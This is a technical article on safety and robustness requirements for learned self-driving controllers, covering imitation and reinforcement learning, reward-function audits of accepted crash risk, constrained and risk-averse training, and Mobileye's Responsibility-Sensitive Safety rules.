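# Safety and robustness requirements for learned controllers in self-driving vehicles

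## What a learned driving controller does and what can go wrong

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver for all or part of a trip. Driverless taxis have carried the public in a few cities since 2020. Engineers used to write most of the rules in this software by hand, but they increasingly train neural networks instead. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions of numbers to fit examples or to raise a score. Self-driving vehicles have long used these networks to recognise pedestrians and traffic lights, and now also use them to set the vehicle's path and speed.

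A learned driving controller is a neural network that chooses how the car drives. The function it has learned is called a policy, and the part of the software that picks the path and speed for the next few seconds is called the planner. There are two main ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce recorded human driving. In reinforcement learning, it drives by trial and error, nearly always in simulation, and training adjusts it to collect more reward.

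### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car is travelling at 40 km/h down a two-way street, and 30 metres ahead a delivery van has stopped half in its lane. Perception software turns camera, radar and laser data into a description of the scene, which includes the stationary van, an oncoming car and a cyclist behind. Prediction software estimates where each will be over the next few seconds, and predicts that the oncoming car will reach the van at about the same time as the self-driving car. The planner then chooses between waiting and crossing the centre line. It usually outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions with a time for each. Control software converts the trajectory into a steering angle and brake pressure, and the cycle repeats several times a second with new sensor data.

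In the traditional design, each of these stages is a separate module. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), credits this design with clear objectives for each module and failures that are fairly easy to locate. Its weakness is in what passes between modules, because a perception module can score well at detecting objects and still leave out information the planner needs.

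Any stage of the driving software can be learned. A company may train only the planner, which receives a list of objects from other software, or it may train one network for the whole chain, which engineers call end-to-end driving. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one end-to-end design that maps a camera image, the car's own measurements and a navigation command directly to an action. Most end-to-end systems built recently are less direct. Guan and colleagues explain that many keep intermediate descriptions of the scene, such as a grid of occupied space, but train them all to serve the final plan.

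The form of the output affects safety because other software can test a trajectory against the road edge and nearby obstacles before the car follows it, while a bare steering command is much harder to test. A drawback of joint training is that when a unified network fails, engineers may struggle to tell which part caused the failure.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the state is the positions and speeds of the car, the van and all other road users at one moment, together with the route. Sensors capture only part of the state, since a pedestrian may be standing behind the van. The action is what the planner does next, such as changing speed or choosing a new trajectory. The policy maps states to actions. After each action, the reward function assigns a number called the reward, perhaps a fraction of a point for progress and a large negative number for a collision.

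The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole drive, usually with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and affects how cautious the controller is. With ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, a crash ten seconds away counts for only about 37% of its full penalty. The usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, E[G], which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes as maximising "a cumulative expected reward".

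"Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, and this makes the goal neutral about risk. Suppose that waiting behind the van earns 8 points every time. Overtaking at once earns 10 points if it goes well, and a collision costs 1,000. If p is the chance of a collision, the expected return of overtaking is

10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p,

which beats 8 whenever p is below 1 in 505. At a collision risk of 1 in 1,000 the average is 8.99, so training favours overtaking. The crash enters the sum as a cost of 1.01 points per attempt, exactly as a small and certain delay would. Two policies with the same average count as equally good however widely their outcomes spread.

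A larger collision penalty lowers the risk the policy will accept, but the policy still trades risk for reward. At 100,000 points per collision, the threshold falls to about 1 in 50,000. If a simulator runs the manoeuvre 10,000 times at that level of risk, there is about an 82% chance that no collision occurs, and the policy can't learn from a penalty it never receives in training. Some researchers therefore use a risk-averse objective, which gives bad outcomes more weight than they would have in an average.

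### Learning from recordings

Imitation learning needs no reward function. Engineers record people driving and train the network to do what the human did in the same situation. Human driving logs are plentiful, and Guan and colleagues find that imitation is still more common than reinforcement learning in end-to-end systems.

When the policy drives, a small error can put the car slightly to one side of where a human would have been. Good drivers are rarely in that position, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and the next error tends to be larger. A difference between the situations in training and those on the road is called distribution shift, and here the policy's own driving causes it. For example, *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that when SimLingo, a camera-based model, drove in simulation, it came much closer to colliding with other vehicles, measured in seconds to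 impact, than the expert drives in its training data ever had.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how small an error can make a learned driving controller fail. The researchers tested leading end-to-end models on ordinary turns at junctions, in simulators that rebuild real streets from driving data. When they placed one model, garage, where the human driver had been, it planned a point more than a metre off the human path in 2–3% of the frames inside a junction. The figure rose to 12% when garage drove on from its own positions. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry made garage fail 3 of 17 turns that it otherwise passed, and another model 14 of 44. When the researchers corrected each plan for the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees, 7 of 10 failed garage turns finished without incident. The same correction in a random direction rescued none.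 On straight roads, most of the models steered back after drifting, so compounding error is not equally dangerous everywhere.

The standard remedy is to train on the states the policy itself reaches. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the policy drives, a teacher supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. Gao and colleagues started with an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the turns in one simulator, where the recorded human drive passed all of them. Further training on driving logs raised the model's pass rate to 51%, and DAgger raised it to 76%.

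Reinforcement learning also exposes a policy to the consequences of its own errors, and it needs no teacher. However, *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that it relies on handcrafted rewards. An engineer who moves from imitation to reinforcement learning therefore reduces distribution shift but has to define good driving numerically. Some shift remains because a simulator never exactly matches the road.

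### Replayed and reactive tests

The same gap affects testing. An open-loop test gives the policy a moment from a recorded drive and scores its plan, often by how far it is from what the human did. The plan is never carried out, so the policy doesn't face the situations it would lead to. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a widely used driving simulator, calls a low error on recorded data "necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability".

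On NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores four-second plans made from logged frames, four of the models that Gao and colleagues tested planned 86–95% of turns successfully. When the same four models controlled the car, they passed between 9% and 68% of turns, although the scoring rule was more lenient. One model passed 68% of turns on one simulator and 9% on another, so the score depends on the simulator as well as the policy.

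Researchers often call a test closed-loop if the vehicle's own actions change what it sees next, whether or not other traffic reacts. In a replayed test, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind may drive straight into it, but that collision is not evidence that the tested car drove badly. In full closed-loop simulation, other road users react too, which makes it a better test of merging or overtaking, but the simulated road users may not behave like real ones. The turning study shows how fragile replay is. On one of the simulators, replayed human drives scored 0.88 in scenes without added traffic and 0.15 once the simulator inserted scripted vehicles, because a recording cannot steer around a car that was not there when it was made.

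### Four kinds of failure

A crash may result from the wrong training objective. For example, a car might squeeze through too small a gap beside a delivery van because its reward function gives more weight to saving a few seconds than to avoiding a small risk of collision. The policy has learned this objective well, so more training on the same rewards will make the problem worse.

Distribution shift can cause a failure even when the reward function is sensible. For example, a planner trained on dry, clearly marked streets might follow ruts into the oncoming lane when snow hides the lane lines.

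Hardware and software faults are familiar from ordinary engineering. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, gives the example of a faulty brake caliper that pulls the car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. A spare component can often take over from a broken one, but it helps much less with distribution shift, because a backup computer running the same policy will make the same misjudgement.

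Finally, other road users can cause a crash even when the car's plan is correct. For example, a driver running a red light may hit the car from the side as it enters a junction on green. A planner can reduce this risk by detecting such drivers and slowing down, but it cannot eliminate the risk.

European law makes a similar distinction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, uses "functional safety" for hazards caused by malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards that arise without a fault in the system, such as missed detections, fog and other people's foreseeable errors. Most problems specific to learned planners fall into the second category. It is hard for outsiders to separate the causes of a crash, because public records seldom describe how the developer trained the component that chose the path.

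### Driving with nobody to take over

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving everywhere). At Levels 1 and 2, a person supervises all the time. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over within seconds of a request. At Level 4, if something breaks or conditions leave the range the designers intended, the system has to bring the vehicle to safety without relying on a person to take over.

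That intended range, called the operational design domain, consists of the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. It can be as narrow as a military base in daylight at up to 25 miles per hour. Only Level 5 systems have no such limits. A narrow domain reduces distribution shift but does not eliminate it. For example, a sofa lying on a sunny, fully mapped street is inside the domain but may be absent from the training data.

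A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a safe state called the minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. What this requires depends on the failure. A car with a backup power supply may be able to leave the freeway lanes and park on the shoulder, while one with a more serious failure may have to stop where it is. "Minimal" is relative, so a car stopped in a live traffic lane can meet the definition and still be in danger. The vehicle must also plan where to stop, possibly with damaged equipment.

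Many driverless vehicles can call on a remote assistant, who looks through the cameras and may tell the vehicle that an object in its lane is an empty bag, or suggest a path around roadworks. Under the SAE definitions, the assistant only gives advice and the vehicle still performs the whole driving task, so a Level 4 system that uses remote assistance is still Level 4.

The SAE International levels describe which parts of driving are the human's responsibility and which are the system's. SAE bases the levels on a system's design, regardless of how well it performs, and sets no safety requirements, so a Level 4 label is not evidence that a vehicle drives well.

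### Assurance and the five requirements

Providing that evidence is part of assurance, which means giving other people good grounds to believe that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers often organise these grounds into a structured argument called a safety case. According to the European Commission, automated driving systems are too complex for track tests alone, so manufacturers must also document the absence of unreasonable risk across the relevant scenarios and over the system's lifetime. Its 2022 text defines risk as unreasonable when the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Because this standard concerns overall risk, a fleet could meet it while repeating the same error that no competent human would make. UN News (2026) reported that new United Nations rules also require manufacturers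 to show that their virtual tests are credible and to monitor vehicles after they enter service.

A learned controller that drives with nobody ready to take over therefore has to meet five requirements:

1. Collision avoidance: the vehicle does not cause crashes, and where physics allows it also escapes those that other people's mistakes would bring about.
2. Robustness: the policy still drives acceptably in situations that its training did not contain, including the ones its own small errors create.
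3. Risk aversion: a small chance of a severe crash weighs more than a good average can make up for, whether the training objective or a separate check on the plans achieves this.
4. Recovery: after a fault, a blocked road or a collision, the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition by itself and does no further harm on the way.
5. Checkable evidence: the developer can demonstrate the other four in a form that regulators and outside experts are able to examine, before the vehicles enter service and while they drive.

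## How much crash risk published reward functions accept

In the overtaking example, a collision penalty of 1,000 points made crossing the centre line worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash was below 1 in 505. Any reward function that adds points for progress and subtracts points for collisions has such a threshold, even if its designers never calculated it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated it for other researchers' published reward functions.

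"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published from 2017 to 2020. It examines 10 of them closely, using correspondence with their authors to fill in details the papers omitted. Its findings describe research prototypes from that period, not the private reward functions of companies that run driverless taxis. Its method for working out how much crash risk a reward function accepts still works on any reward function.

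The audit has eight checks. A reward function is flawed if it rewards a style of driving instead of results, ranks trips differently from people, tolerates more risk than people would, or contains a loophole that training can exploit. The other four checks only raise a warning about missing goals (such as passenger comfort), goals counted twice, tuning by trial and error, or incomplete descriptions. All eight teams that explained their design process had adjusted the reward until the policy drove acceptably, which fits the reward to one algorithm and one test. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, stopping rules and time step.

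### Rewards for driving style

A policy that earns points only on arrival gets very little feedback early in training, because it rarely arrives. Designers therefore add small rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers. Some reward functions gave the car points for staying in the middle of the lane or overtaking, and others penalised it for changing lanes or turning the wheel.

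These hints are wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from an erratic driver. One of the audited teams, which trained a policy in a racing game, noticed that its cars missed the best line through bends because they were rewarded for staying in the centre of the track.

Some forms of shaping are provably harmless. The best-known one, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, gives each state a score Φ for how promising it is and pays a bonus for moving from state s to state s′:

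bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the bonuses over a whole trip add up to the final score minus the starting score. A car therefore earns no net bonus by driving in circles, and the best policy stays the same. None of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping separated it from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

### A crash against a parked car

The simplest test of a reward function's attitude to risk compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car, but of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher score. (One of the seven belonged to the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

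A 2019 reward function for city driving by Jianyu Chen and colleagues gave the car up to 5 points every tenth of a second for its speed and deducted 10 points for a collision. A crash therefore cancelled only about a fifth of a second of driving at the maximum reward. On a 125-metre route, Knox and colleagues estimated a return of 1,225 for a successful trip, 601.5 for a crash halfway and −50 for staying parked.

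Training would still favour avoiding a collision when that takes little time, because a successful trip scores twice as much as the crash. The problem appears when safety requires a long wait. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) discusses an obstacle that blocks the car's path. If the penalties for lost time eventually exceed the collision penalty, driving into the obstacle gives a better return than waiting.

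### The indifference point

The two remaining reward functions ranked parking above a certain crash, but a real trip carries only some chance of one. To find out how much chance they allowed, the audit borrows a tool from utility theory. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds. At the indifference point, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

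Solving for p gives

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)].

If the car succeeds more often than this, driving scores better than parking. For every trip that ends in a crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, and the crashed trip itself covers half the route. The distance per crash is therefore

km per crash = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × trip length.

Suppose that a successful 10 km trip earns 1 point, parking earns 0 and a crash loses c points. If p is the probability of completing the trip without a crash, driving and parking score equally when 0 = p − (1 − p)c, so p/(1 − p) = c. With a penalty of 10, driving beats parking as long as the car goes at least 105 km between crashes. This penalty therefore favors driving even if the car would crash every few days in ordinary use. To require 800,000 km between crashes, the penalty must be about 80,000.

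Trip length matters as much as the penalty. If the same points apply to 1 km trips, a reward function with a penalty of 10 accepts a crash every 10.5 km. The audited figures are so low partly because researchers often train on a single junction. For example, one reward function for crossing junctions gave 1 point for arrival, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. On a route of about 20 metres, its indifference point was 0.11 km per crash.

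The strictest of the nine reward functions in the audit came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and had a collision penalty that grew with the square of the car's speed. It required about 25 successful trips per crash, but the trips were only about 40 metres long, so it allowed one crash every 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated a crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. The LeTS-Drive function allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times as high as that estimate.

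These estimates are rough, partly because the researchers inferred the 40-metre route from the size of the map. On a 1 km route, the same reward would require about 26 km per crash. Simulators also count minor collisions that nobody would report to the police. Neither correction comes close to closing a gap of 2,000. But an indifference point is the worst driving that still scores better than parking, and a trained policy may drive much better than that.

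### Later reward functions

Abouelazm and colleagues found much the same practices three years after the audit. Many reward functions still used a fixed, hand-set collision penalty, which treats a bump at low speed like hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Several papers left out comfort. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, adds that researchers typically combine all goals into one number and try only a few versions of it.

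The indifference test is easy to apply to recent papers if we count only the points for finishing or crashing and score parking as zero. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arrival and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Driving therefore scores higher on average than parking even if the car hits another vehicle on 7 trips out of 10. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 100 for arrival and −50 for a collision, so driving still scores higher with a crash on almost 2 trips out of 3. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026), the collision weight varies at random to produce different kinds of driver in the simulation.

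Small crash penalties are less alarming when the reward is only part of the training objective. Some recent systems also limit the crash rate, give bad outcomes extra weight, or correct dangerous actions while the car drives. Their safety depends on these added measures, because the reward alone does not make the controller cautious enough.

### Why designers keep penalties low

Raising the crash penalty can prevent a policy from learning to drive. Early in training, a policy might crash on half of its trips. With a penalty of 80,000, its average return is about −40,000, while staying parked scores 0. The policy therefore learns to stay parked, which is the right choice while it drives this badly, but it then collects no driving experience and never improves. Rare, very large penalties also make returns noisy, which slows learning.

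Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty during training. In the 10 km example, a penalty of 10 makes driving worthwhile once the policy completes more than 10 trips per crash. When it completes 100, the penalty can rise towards 100, and so on up to 80,000. The low penalties then apply only early in training, and the final policy is optimized for the true reward. Knox and colleagues proposed this approach but left it to others to show that it works in practice.

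The designer still has to choose the final penalty. One suggestion in the audit is to express every outcome in money, because governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth $20, the penalty for one death then equals the value of 580,000 trips.

Another approach is to learn the weights from people's choices between trips. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) defines a reward function as aligned to the extent that it preserves human preferences. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tried to produce an aligned reward function without any driving. Language models propose measurable features of a trip. A person or another model then compares imagined trips, and the method fits weights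 that reproduce those choices. In three simulated tasks, including motorway driving, this worked better than asking a language model to write the reward function. Functions written directly from an extremely detailed description of the goals were often no better aligned than those written with no description.

Comparing trips one pair at a time easily shows that a collision is worse than a delay, but not whether it is as bad as a hundred delays or a hundred thousand. To determine that, people have to compare odds, as they do at an indifference point.

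### Limiting the crash rate

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state an acceptable crash rate directly. It separates the return G from a cost C, which might be 1 for a trip with a collision and 0 otherwise, and solves

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

For one crash per 800,000 km on 10 km trips, the limit d is 1 in 80,000. The usual method combines the two goals with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

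L = E[G] − λ(E[C] − d).

Training updates the policy to increase L, while a second update adjusts λ. λ rises when the policy crashes more often than the limit allows and falls when it crashes less often, though never below zero. The multiplier acts as an automatically adjusted collision penalty, much like the rising penalty that Knox and colleagues proposed.

The algorithm has to measure the crash rate, which is difficult when crashes are rare. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu et al., 2025) explains that collisions become scarcer as the policy improves, so the cost signal fades before violations reach zero. At a limit of 1 in 80,000, most batches of training trips would contain no crash. The constraint also applies to an average, so a policy can take large risks at one junction if it drives safely enough elsewhere.

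Adding a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced collisions only moderately in their experiments. On a long simulated route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway, the collision rate in testing fell from 24% to 17%. At two junctions with traffic lights and heavy traffic, it fell from 26% to 21%.

The researchers' own system had crash rates of 5% on the long routes and 3% at the traffic lights. It learns to predict how other vehicles will react and constrains the predicted risk rather than waiting for collisions. A simple rule-based controller also had a 3% crash rate at the traffic lights, but it crashed on 32% of the long routes. In two further CARLA scenarios, unconstrained reinforcement learning drove fastest but crashed more often than the new system.

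### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Standard reinforcement learning estimates the average return that follows each action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole range of returns, usually as a set of quantiles. The 5% quantile is the return that 5% of drives fall below. To estimate it, training penalises an estimate that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, which pushes the estimate towards the bottom of the range.

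Knowing the distribution doesn't make a controller cautious if it still picks the action with the highest mean. A common risk-averse alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst outcomes. For a chosen fraction α of outcomes,

CVaR_α(G) = E[G | G is among the worst fraction α of returns].

With α = 1, this is the ordinary mean.

Suppose policy A returns 1 on most trips but −100 on one trip in 1,000, while policy B drives more slowly and always returns 0.85. The mean for A is 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899, so standard training, which maximizes the mean, favors A. CVaR here is the average return over the worst 1% of trips, or 10 trips in 1,000. For A, these are one crash and nine normal trips, which average (−100 + 9)/10 = −9.1. The average for B is 0.85, so maximizing CVaR favors B.

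Suppose that A crashes only once in a million trips. The worst 1% then contains 10,000 trips, of which 9,999 are normal, and the average over all 10,000 is about 0.99. A again scores higher than B on the same CVaR. B scores higher only when the tail is narrower than about 0.07% of trips, so the tail level has to be set according to how rare the harm is.

There is a simple formula behind this. If a trip returns 1 or, with a small probability q, −c, then

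CVaR_α = 1 − (q/α)(1 + c), as long as q is below α.

The ordinary mean is 1 − q(1 + c), so using CVaR has the same effect as multiplying the loss from a crash, 1 + c, by 1/α. A tail of 25% makes a crash count four times as much. In the 10 km example with a penalty of 10, this raises the required distance from 105 to 435 km per crash. To reach 800,000 km with that penalty, the tail would have to include only the worst 1 in about 7,300 trips.

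A learned distribution may be too coarse to capture rare crashes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) use 32 quantiles in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*. If these are evenly spaced, the lowest is at about 1.6%, and a crash with a probability of 1 in 10,000 barely affects it. The estimate reflects the danger only once a crash has become fairly likely.

Designers can also combine CVaR with a constraint. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to the safety cost, so that the limit covers the drives with the highest safety cost instead of the average drive. In either case, someone has to choose the tail level. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026), Zhang, Chang and colleagues report that existing methods usually fix the tail level or draw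 it at random during training, then adjust it at deployment using hand-tuned settings or sensor signals. Their own method trains with many different weightings of the outcomes and chooses actions according to the least favorable one.

### What caution costs in simulation

Li and colleagues tested CVaR at a simulated junction without traffic lights. In normal traffic, the car had to turn or go straight. In a harder test, it had to turn left through 50% denser traffic. The table shows how often a drive ended in a collision or a breach of traffic rules ("violations"), how often the car got stuck until time ran out ("frozen"), and its average speed.

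| Controller | Normal: violations | Normal: frozen | Normal: speed | Dense: violations | Dense: frozen | Dense: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.1% | 3.5% | 8.5 m/s | 35.3% | 3.3% | 8.7 m/s |
| SAC with Lagrange multiplier | 12.4% | 13.1% | 7.6 m/s | 23.1% | 9.4% | 8.1 m/s |
| Ensemble of SAC estimates | 15.2% | 5.9% | 7.9 m/s | 28.5% | 4.5% | 8.1 m/s |
| Ensemble with CVaR | 10.1% | 0.1% | 7.8 m/s | 15.5% | 1.2% | 7.5 m/s |
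| Fixed safety filter | 4.6% | 86.2% | 3.8 m/s | 3.4% | 88.1% | 3.2 m/s |
| CVaR with adaptive filter | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.3 m/s | 7.9% | 5.8% | 6.7 m/s |

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement indicates how uncertain their predictions are. Adding a learned distribution and CVaR to the ensemble cut violations by a third in normal traffic and by almost half in dense traffic, with little loss of speed. The safety filter is a run-time check that changes the policy's action when the car gets too close to an obstacle. With fixed limits, the filter prevented most violations, but mainly by keeping the car nearly stationary. The full system loosens the limits when the networks agree and tightens them when they disagree. It drove 14% slower than plain SAC in normal traffic and 23% slower in dense traffic.

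The researchers also varied the tail level. With a very narrow tail, the controller treated ordinary traffic as hazardous and the car froze, while using the mean led to more violations. They settled on 25%, a good compromise for this simulation, where the best controller still committed a violation on about 1 crossing in 22. A 25% tail is far too wide, however, for crashes that should happen once in 80,000 trips.

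This reward function probably has the old ranking problem too. A collision subtracted 50 points, while the controller with the fixed filter averaged about −175 per drive in normal traffic, mostly because it sometimes got stuck. An early crash would have scored better than most of those long waits.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel et al., 2026) ranks the controller's goals instead of weighing crashes against progress. Safety comes first, followed by keeping clear of hazards, staying in the lane, progress and comfort. The controller discards actions that are clearly worse for safety, then compares the remaining ones on the next goal. A small tolerance prevents it from standing still just to gain a tiny amount of clearance.

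They trained this controller to cross junctions in CARLA. In the densest traffic, its collision rate was 35%, against 54% for IQN, a standard distributional algorithm trained on a weighted sum of the same goals. The car also completed more of its route, 69% against 56%, so standing still does not explain the lower collision rate. An earlier paper, *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), kept a single reward but added a term for risky situations. This reduced the collision rate in dense traffic from 62% to 39%, and the cars maintained efficient speeds.

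When Abouelazm and colleagues used CVaR to compare actions in the ranked system, the collision rate in the densest traffic rose to 74%, compared with 51% when they used all quantiles with the same settings. They attribute the difference to reducing a distribution to one statistic, which discards information and makes the comparison more sensitive to noise. CVaR therefore doesn't guarantee safer driving, since its benefit depends on how well the policy has learned the tail and on how the controller uses it.

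A risk-averse objective also can't account for a danger that is missing from the data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows this in a toy driving task where the car plans from a fixed set of recorded experience. A shortcut has a better average return than a safe detour but ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. When the data establish the crash probability, a planner using CVaR rejects the shortcut. When the data contain too few examples of the hazard, a planner that applies CVaR to its single best estimate still takes the shortcut and crashes. A planner that considers a range of crash probabilities consistent with the data chooses safely at every amount of data tested.

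## Mobileye's safe-distance rules around a learned planner

Collision penalties, limits on the crash rate and risk-averse objectives are all ways to train a policy to be cautious. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued that training on average reward can't ensure that crashes are extremely rare. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance technology and is developing driverless taxis. They wanted the policy to learn only what the car should try to do, and a planner with no learned parts to enforce the safety limits. A year later they published rules that such a planner could enforce.

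### Why larger penalties do not help

Suppose an overtaking policy receives a reward between −1 and 1 for a trip without a crash and −r for a trip with one. If the probability of a crash on each trip is p, crashes lower the average reward by about pr. When r is much smaller than 1/p, this loss is too small to discourage reckless overtaking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the penalty must be far larger than 1/p.

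A penalty of that size makes returns extremely noisy. The variance, which measures how widely returns spread around their average, is roughly

Var(R) ≈ pr².

Even at r = 1/p, this equals 1/p.

For a crash probability of one in a million, the penalty must therefore be at least a million points. With a penalty of exactly a million, crashes lower the average return by one point, while the variance of the return is about a million and its standard deviation about 1,000 points. A policy that crashes twice as often has an average return one point lower, and engineers would need about 12 million trips with each policy before that difference is twice its statistical error. Raising the penalty to 10 million does not help, because it multiplies both the difference and its statistical error by 10.

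Many reinforcement learning algorithms use sampled trips to estimate how a small change to the policy would affect the average return, so this noise affects their estimates. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, but the baseline has to come from the same noisy data. With any algorithm, a policy that crashes once in a million trips needs a million trips on average to produce one crash to learn from.

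### Learned preferences and fixed constraints

In the 2016 design, the learned policy chooses only a target speed, a position across the road and a label for each nearby vehicle: give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The researchers call these choices Desires. A conventional optimisation program then searches for the trajectory of ten points, spaced 0.1 seconds apart, that best fits them. The give-way label, for example, adds no penalty if the car reaches the place where the two paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle.

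The planner rejects any trajectory that leaves the road or comes close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. This works like an infinite penalty, except that the penalty doesn't have to be estimated during training.

The researchers demonstrated the design on a double merge, where traffic joins from both sides of a short stretch of road and some vehicles must cross to the other side. They first trained the policy on human driving, then improved it through self-play, in which two groups of simulated cars took turns learning for ten rounds. Because the software and data were proprietary, the researchers called this a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. They released videos but did not report crash rates.

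The constraints were only as reliable as the predictions they used. If the planner expected another car to slow down and it sped up instead, a trajectory could satisfy every constraint and still end in a collision.

### The safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, replaced most of this prediction with limits on what other road users can reasonably do. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It has five rules:

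1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave enough room when cutting in.
3. Yield to avoid a crash, even with the right of way.
4. Take care where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another.

The rules restrict the car's movement regardless of how the software chose it, so they can serve as a run-time check on a learned planner.

For the first rule, consider one car following another. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume it can, while the rear car is still accelerating and takes a moment to respond. The minimum safe distance is

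d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The four terms are:

- **v_r ρ** is the distance that the rear car covers at its initial speed v_r during the response time ρ. Here it is 20 × 0.5 = 10 m.
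- **½aρ²** is the extra distance if the rear car accelerates at rate a during that time. Here it is 0.25 m.
- **(v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min)** is the rear car's stopping distance from its new speed when it brakes at b_min, the weakest braking the rules allow it. From 21 m/s, this is 441/8 = 55.1 m.
- **v_f²/(2b_max)** is the stopping distance of the front car, which has speed v_f and brakes at b_max. It reduces the required gap because the front car also moves forward before it stops. Here it is 400/16 = 25 m.

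The total is 40.4 m. The formula compares only the stopping points because the front car brakes harder. Once the two speeds are equal, the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped, so if they haven't collided by then, they didn't collide earlier.

The required distance depends heavily on the assumed limits. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Assumption | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Values in the example | 40.4 m |
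| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

### Responding to an unsafe distance

A gap can become unsafe without any mistake by the rear car, for example when the front car brakes. RSS then requires a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car must not accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. It must not set off again while the distance is unsafe.

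The proof is by induction. Two cars cannot collide while the distance between them is safe. When it first becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for the proper response, which keeps the cars apart until the distance is safe again or the rear car stops. The same argument then applies again. A car in traffic can check each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, so it doesn't need to consider every combination of their movements.

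### Sideways distance, priority and hidden road users

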